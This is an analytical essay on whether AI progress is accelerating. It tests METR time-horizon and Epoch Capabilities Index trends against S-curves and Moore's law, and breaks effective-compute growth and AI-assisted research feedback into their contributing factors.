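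Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the rate of progress has changed on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some point, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. A flexible curve that fits past data closely but predicts badly does poorly in this test.

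On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. The result held when Epoch AI included only the main numbered releases, and when it adjusted for companies releasing models more often. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test supports a speed-up but does not give a precise rate.

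WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on these conditions in training. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

### The case for an S-shaped curve

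In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data are also compatible with a coming plateau. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and then levels off, to the data. They found that the curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025.

They also proposed a model in which two technologies multiply:

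horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base part represents the underlying language model, and the reasoning part represents what reasoning training adds. Each follows its own sigmoid, and as one levels off the other can drive growth, so their product may look exponential for years. In the fit, the base part passed its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning part would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Growth would then end without another breakthrough of similar size. The structure resembles Moore's division of growth into contributing factors, one of which was about to run out.

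The single sigmoid fitted much better than METR's exponential by the researchers' measure, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But an error measured in minutes depends mostly on the few models with the longest horizons. A 10% error on the best model in their data, at 173 minutes, counts ten times as much as a twofold error on the first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair for this reason, and that their two-part model had more adjustable numbers.

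METR objects that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can change the predicted ceiling enormously.

Later models give a better test of the single sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its midpoint, which for this curve is June 2025. Leading models then had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. The ceiling would be four to five hours on METR's newer tasks, which gave longer horizons for the models of that time. Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling in February 2026, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a lower limit of 5.3 hours. Mythos Preview then went beyond what METR could measure, so the single sigmoid was proved wrong within months.

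The two-part model is harder to reject because its forecast stays close to METR's trend of doubling every seven months until July 2026. Extending that trend from 173 minutes in November 2025 gives about six hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 was already at twice that level in February, so both forecasts were too low, even allowing for the change of tasks.

In the two-part model, each part has reached at least half its final value by June 2026, so the horizon can grow less than fourfold after that, to a ceiling below about 25 hours. METR's old tasks can't test that ceiling. The continued exponential growth reported in November counts against a plateau, though it came only a few months after the predicted turning point. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how weakly the data supported an exponential forecast, and the wide intervals support that point. They did not claim that their own forecast was rigorous.

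### The evidence beside Moore's

The table compares the data Moore had in 1965 with METR's data from January 2026. Moore's doubling time is the least-squares estimate from his five points.

| | Moore, 1965 | METR, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data points | 5 | 11 leading models since 2023, plus 3 earlier ones |
| Length of record | 6 years | nearly 7 years |
| Doubling time | 12.0 months (10.7–13.7) | 4.3 months since 2023 (3.5–5.3) |
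| What is measured | components on a chip | human time for tasks that a model completes half the time |
| Latest point | about 60 components | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Selection | advanced devices from one company | best models at release, from several companies |

METR has more data points than Moore had, over a slightly longer period. Its measurements from the first GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 4.5 span 6.5 doublings, compared with about six in Moore's data. Extrapolating either trend by ten years goes well beyond the data.

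The measurements of AI progress are much weaker than Moore's. Laws could recover Moore's counts from data sheets half a century later, but the interval for a single recent AI model is so wide that its upper end is four times its lower end. Moore's unit also meant the same thing everywhere on his chart, since a chip with 64 components has exactly twice as many as one with 32. He could also count 65,000 components as easily as 64.

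Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall lack a proper scale. A two-hour task, for example, is not twice as difficult as a one-hour task in any comparable sense. This is a problem for general claims about AI's ability, but less of a problem for the narrower claim that models are completing longer and longer tasks of a certain kind, measured by how long the tasks take people.

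Both records follow the best performers, which is a reasonable way to describe the limit of a technology but misleading about typical products. AI benchmark scores may also rise faster than the models' usefulness, because companies can train models on problems that resemble the benchmarks. Component counts don't have this problem, since a chip maker can raise them only by making chips with more components.

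### Is the speed-up an effect of the tasks?

Both of METR's task sets show faster growth in the shorter periods, so the change of tasks in January 2026 didn't cause the speed-up. The scale might have contributed to it, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models went through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which makes the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 look shorter.

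Growth stayed fast above that range. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days. The doubling time is 158 days if we start instead from OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and had a horizon of 121 minutes. Each estimate uses two uncertain points, but both are shorter than 196 days.

A more serious limitation is that nearly all this evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Companies can use the same kind of checking to train models, so one would expect the fastest progress in these subjects. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on the messier and tidier halves of their tasks, though models did worse on the messier half. But all of those tasks were scored automatically.

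The evidence from records of real work is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without help. The lower half of the table shows rough horizons, calculated by fitting METR's curve to the success rates for two lengths of task.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
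| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rates, but it was far below the 16 hours that the best models had reached on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents completed many more of the long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones.

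Naam gets a similar 80% horizon for OpenAI (16 minutes, after adjusting for faulty tasks) and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that forecasts based on the ECI and METR's data overstate OpenAI's figure 33-fold, and he thinks the gap is growing. Differences in how well people know a project explain part of the gap. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a program's regular maintainers to fix problems in it, so an hour on METR's scale may be only a few minutes for an expert who knows the project. Such a difference would not affect the growth rate if it stayed constant, but a growing gap would.

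Success rates in the company data may understate progress, because researchers choose the agents' tasks and may assign harder ones as the models improve. Even so, high benchmark scores don't guarantee competent work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

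### Or of a single step?

A one-off jump can look like faster growth. Suppose horizons double every 196 days for two years, and a new technique also raises them fourfold halfway through. Over the two years, they double 5.7 times, or once every 128 days. That is about the rate METR measured for the period since 2023, even though the underlying rate in this example never changed.

In Epoch AI's test, reasoning models did bring such a jump, but they also improved faster than other models afterwards. The calculations that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 support this, because both models came out after the first reasoning models, so the calculations exclude the original jump. The jump therefore explains part of the speed-up but probably not all. The faster trend has lasted only since late 2024 and could still be the steep part of one technology's S-curve.

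The same question arises about a possible second acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no other change of rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

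Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also cautioned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with its competitors. Going by the two ECI rates, progress across the leading models sped up much less, from 14 to 16.4 points a year. That is an increase of 17%, and some of it may come from differences between the two versions of the index.

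## What could slow AI's rate: separating it into its causes

Moore foresaw the slowdown of 1975 by splitting past growth into its contributing factors and asking how long each could last. Forecasters can do the same for AI by splitting the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms reach the same performance with a third of the computation, a company with the same chips has three times the effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, higher hardware spending and better algorithms, and estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative.

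### Four factors

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before. Those two rates multiply to 5.2, so together they account for all of the growth.

Training costs have risen because companies use more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 2.5 a year for the number of chips, weighted by cost. Like Moore's "cleverness", that factor is the growth left over after accounting for the other causes. The table also includes a mid-range estimate for algorithms.

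| Contributing factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per training run | 2.5 times | 1.3 | depends on money, chip supply and power |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 times | 0.5 | likely to end around 2027 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 0.6 | uneven, with jumps when buyers switch to new chips |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times | 1.6 | very uncertain |
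| All together | about 16 times | 4.0 | |

Better chips contribute the least of the three main sources. Companies get three times as many doublings from spending more.

### Money

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in effective compute to run out. A company that waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so beyond some length a later, shorter run overtakes an earlier one. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects leading models to reach it around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer, effective compute would grow 11-fold a year instead of 16-fold, unless companies made up the difference with more chips.

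The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate, their combined share would rise from 20% to 40% in two and a half years and to 80% in just under five. After that they could grow little faster than the world total. Chip makers relied on a similarly limited source of growth in the early 2000s, when they kept raising clock speeds by letting processors run hotter.

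Growth in the world's supply of AI computing power has slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying that growth by the gain in performance per dollar gives the same 2.5-fold growth (1.70 × 1.49). Total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Four more years of 70% growth would take it above $8 trillion. You calculates that once the leading companies can no longer gain share, fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year. He thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds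 up economic growth.

The Information argues that capital is already becoming the main bottleneck, and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at Anthropic's expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Rental prices for AI chips support Epoch's view for now. They rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, which suggests that buyers had money but couldn't find enough chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes Anthropic's paying customers running into usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand.

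### Power and memory chips

The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Power therefore grew by a factor of 2.3 a year and computing capacity by 3.3. Computing capacity per watt grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, which matches the 40% annual gain in the energy efficiency of AI chips. If the power available to the largest sites stopped growing, efficiency alone would double their computing capacity about every two years.

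Such a slowdown would be visible in advance, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. In November 2026 the largest known site had the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, the capacity of the largest site will have doubled about every 11 months. But companies can spread a training run over several sites, so the largest site does not strictly limit the size of a run.

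Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, expects memory to be a bigger problem than power. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views, he thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year, but that high-bandwidth memory is severely short. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $1 trillion, about as much as the world was spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. On those figures, American power supply would not become the limit much before money did. A memory shortage would most affect running models, which memory bandwidth already limits.

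### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency differ far more than those for hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several, including the best-known, a threefold gain estimated by Anson Ho and colleagues, and a later estimate of tenfold by Ho.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
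|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | about 1.6 times | fixed data and model size |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho | 10 times | all stages of training |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16 to 60 times | catching up, 2023 to 2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's analysis follows the models that reach a given score with the least computation, even if other models reached that score earlier. Companies behind the leaders can learn from them, so the rate it finds may be a poor measure of how fast the leaders improve.

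Algorithmic progress also seems to depend on the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from small models to measure how much each had contributed. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Including those they had not tested, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the difference between the two estimates seems to come from algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

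This is a problem for Moore's method, which treats the factors as independent. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T stops growing, better algorithms help only until A equals T, and after that they add nothing. A forecaster who had seen computation grow fivefold a year and algorithms threefold would expect the threefold gain to survive a halt in computation. In this example it would soon disappear.

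Data causes a similar difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year. Some of what researchers record as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that companies can gain only once from filtering poor text out of a training set, but they think companies can keep producing new practice tasks for the later stages of training, perhaps with AI's help.

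### From computation to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned growth in computation into a forecast of METR's time horizons. In their model the horizon depends only on effective compute,

horizon = F(A × C),

where C is training computation and A is algorithmic efficiency. Improving the algorithms takes experiments, which use computation of their own, E:

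yearly growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β.

The exponent β describes how much harder further improvements become to find as A rises, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If companies increase training and experiments at the same rate, the growth rates of both parts of effective compute are proportional to that of total computation. Halving the growth rate of computation therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon and doubles its doubling time.

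The result holds only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computation. If F is a power law, their horizons should lie on straight lines with the same slope when plotted on logarithmic axes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for Meta's use of the same amount of text to train small and large models. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

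Whitfill and colleagues don't treat this as decisive. They had only two families, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten slightly at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending on computation, in which growth slows from about 2028. This delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% success by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining growth happens at the slower rate. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late rather than two.

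Those dates were projected from the old seven-month doubling time, and models have since improved faster than that. If horizons have kept doubling every four months since METR's measurement of at least 16 hours, models will reach the one-month milestone at 50% success in 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. The delays would then apply to longer tasks and higher success rates.

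How much a slowdown matters depends mostly on whether algorithms need ever more computation to improve. Suppose training budgets stop growing, but chips keep getting 49% better per dollar each year. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold instead of 16-fold, and the doubling time for horizons lengthens from seven months to about 13. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress slows too, and the doubling time lengthens to about 29 months. In a version of the model where human researchers also contribute to better algorithms, halving the growth of computation still cut the growth of horizons by about 45%.

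### What the four factors leave out

With a slope of 0.45, 16-fold annual growth in effective compute implies that horizons double every 6.7 months. That fits the record from 2019 to 2025, but the match is hardly independent confirmation, because similar data went into both the slope and the trend. For horizons to double every four months, effective compute would have to grow about 100-fold a year, roughly six times the 16-fold growth assumed here.

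The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no such gap. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in computation adds about 15 points to a model's score. The four factors would then add about 18 points a year, more than the 14 that Epoch AI measures. So the missing factor may be specific to the programming tasks that make up most of METR's set, or the slope estimated from two older model families may be wrong for newer models.

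Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. In this stage of training, a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It works best where software can check the answers, as with METR's tasks. Companies publish little about how much computation they use for it, but rapid growth from a small base has to end. Suppose a company starts by using 1% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for the rest of training, and raises that ratio tenfold a year. After two years it uses equal amounts for each, and a few months later reinforcement learning takes up most of its training computation. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

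The other candidate is the computation a model uses when it answers, because models often do better when they work on a problem for longer. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. That share must have started at 1% or less. Even if it started at 0.01%, one more such rise would take it to 100%. Use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was still doubling about every month in the autumn, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But use can't keep growing faster than the world's capacity for running agents, which grew only 4.6-fold in a year.

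If these two sources explain the recent speed-up, they are like the better packing of components before 1975, and once they ran out, horizons would go back to doubling about every seven months. Nobody outside the companies has the data to confirm this.

### Would this have worked for semiconductors?

One researcher objected to a similar use of effective compute in the AI Futures model, which forecasts AI development. He guessed that the same exercise would have failed for semiconductors in 1990. In a rough plot of data up to 2010, chip progress tracked time better than it tracked the logarithm of the industry's revenue and investment. He therefore preferred extending AI's trend as a straight line until companies stop investing or AI greatly speeds up research.

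Another commenter asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't alter the trend if a large change would break it. Each improvement in chips was harder than the last, but better computers also helped engineers design better chips. These two forces may have roughly cancelled out, which could hide the effect of small changes in investment.

The objection exposes a real weakness. Computation and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so their history can't show whether horizons follow computation or time. The Llama and Qwen comparison helps, but it covers only training computation, not the effect of experiments on algorithms. Still, the evidence from chips comes from a quick plot that compares progress with a whole industry's money rather than with the size of a particular training run. The researcher himself suspected that time horizons might be more like clock speed than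 like the number of transistors. For clock speed, the straight line predicted better until 2004 and then failed badly.

Companies can also substitute one factor for another. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. Moving all research computation to final runs would allow a single tenfold increase in the computation they use, equal to about 17 months of growth at the recent rate, but it would end the experiments that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers can replace experimental computation was inconclusive.

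### AI as a contributor to its own progress

Better chips helped engineers design chips, but AI may eventually do most of the research on AI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a sign of this at OpenAI, where contributors to the Codex programming tool merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in spring 2025 and 8% a year later.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in researchers or computation. In their model that requires

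return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithms > 1.

The first term is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, based on the relation between computation and ECI scores. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

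They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a gain of about 16 points since early 2025, and 4^(1/16) is 1.09, or about 9% per point. The loop was therefore not yet self-sustaining. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens that conclusion, but they also think each new point has been adding more than the last.

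The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the required gain drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If they improve 1.6-fold a year, the required gain rises to 36%.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% the product is a little under 0.6, so a lasting 1% increase in research effort would eventually make algorithms more than 2% better instead of 1%. That would partly offset a slowdown in computation.

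Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a less settled answer by separating two kinds of improvement. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI does more work per chip. If only capability improves, the same chips have to handle more and more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to stay above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. This happens in 49% of simulations that allow for the uncertainty.

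The two results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's present strength, while Tadepalli extends recent rates indefinitely. Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of computation for training and experiments, so 49% is too high if those shortages matter. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in the simulations. An acceleration occurs in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of the runs with the fastest fifth.

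### Half the rate or a plateau

The following example is arithmetic, not a forecast. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which is 13.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 27 months if it doubles every eight. The last column of the table uses the growth of Intel's highest desktop clock speed after 2004, which was 16% in ten years.

| Months from now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months | Plateau like clock speed |
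|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 16 hours |
| 13.5 | 167 hours | 52 hours | 16 hours |
| 27 | about 1,700 hours | 167 hours | 17 hours |

Halving the rate delays the working month by a little over a year. On the plateau it would take almost 160 years.

Horizons themselves would be slow to show which of the two was happening. The ratio between the eight-month path and the plateau would double every eight months. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended about 3.5-fold in either direction from its middle on a logarithmic scale, and the two paths would take about 14 months to differ by that much.

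A fall in the gain from each tenfold increase in effective compute would be an earlier sign of a plateau. If progress slows only because computation is growing more slowly, each tenfold increase will take longer but should still multiply the horizon by about 2.8, or add about 15 ECI points. If AI is approaching a plateau, each increase will bring less than the one before, even if computation keeps growing as fast. Companies could hide the resulting slowdown for a time by spending more on computation.

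A company can check this by repeating the Llama and Qwen comparison with each new generation. It would train models of several sizes with the same algorithms and see whether the slope stays the same. Outsiders mostly can't do this, because reliable figures for training computation have been scarce since 2024.
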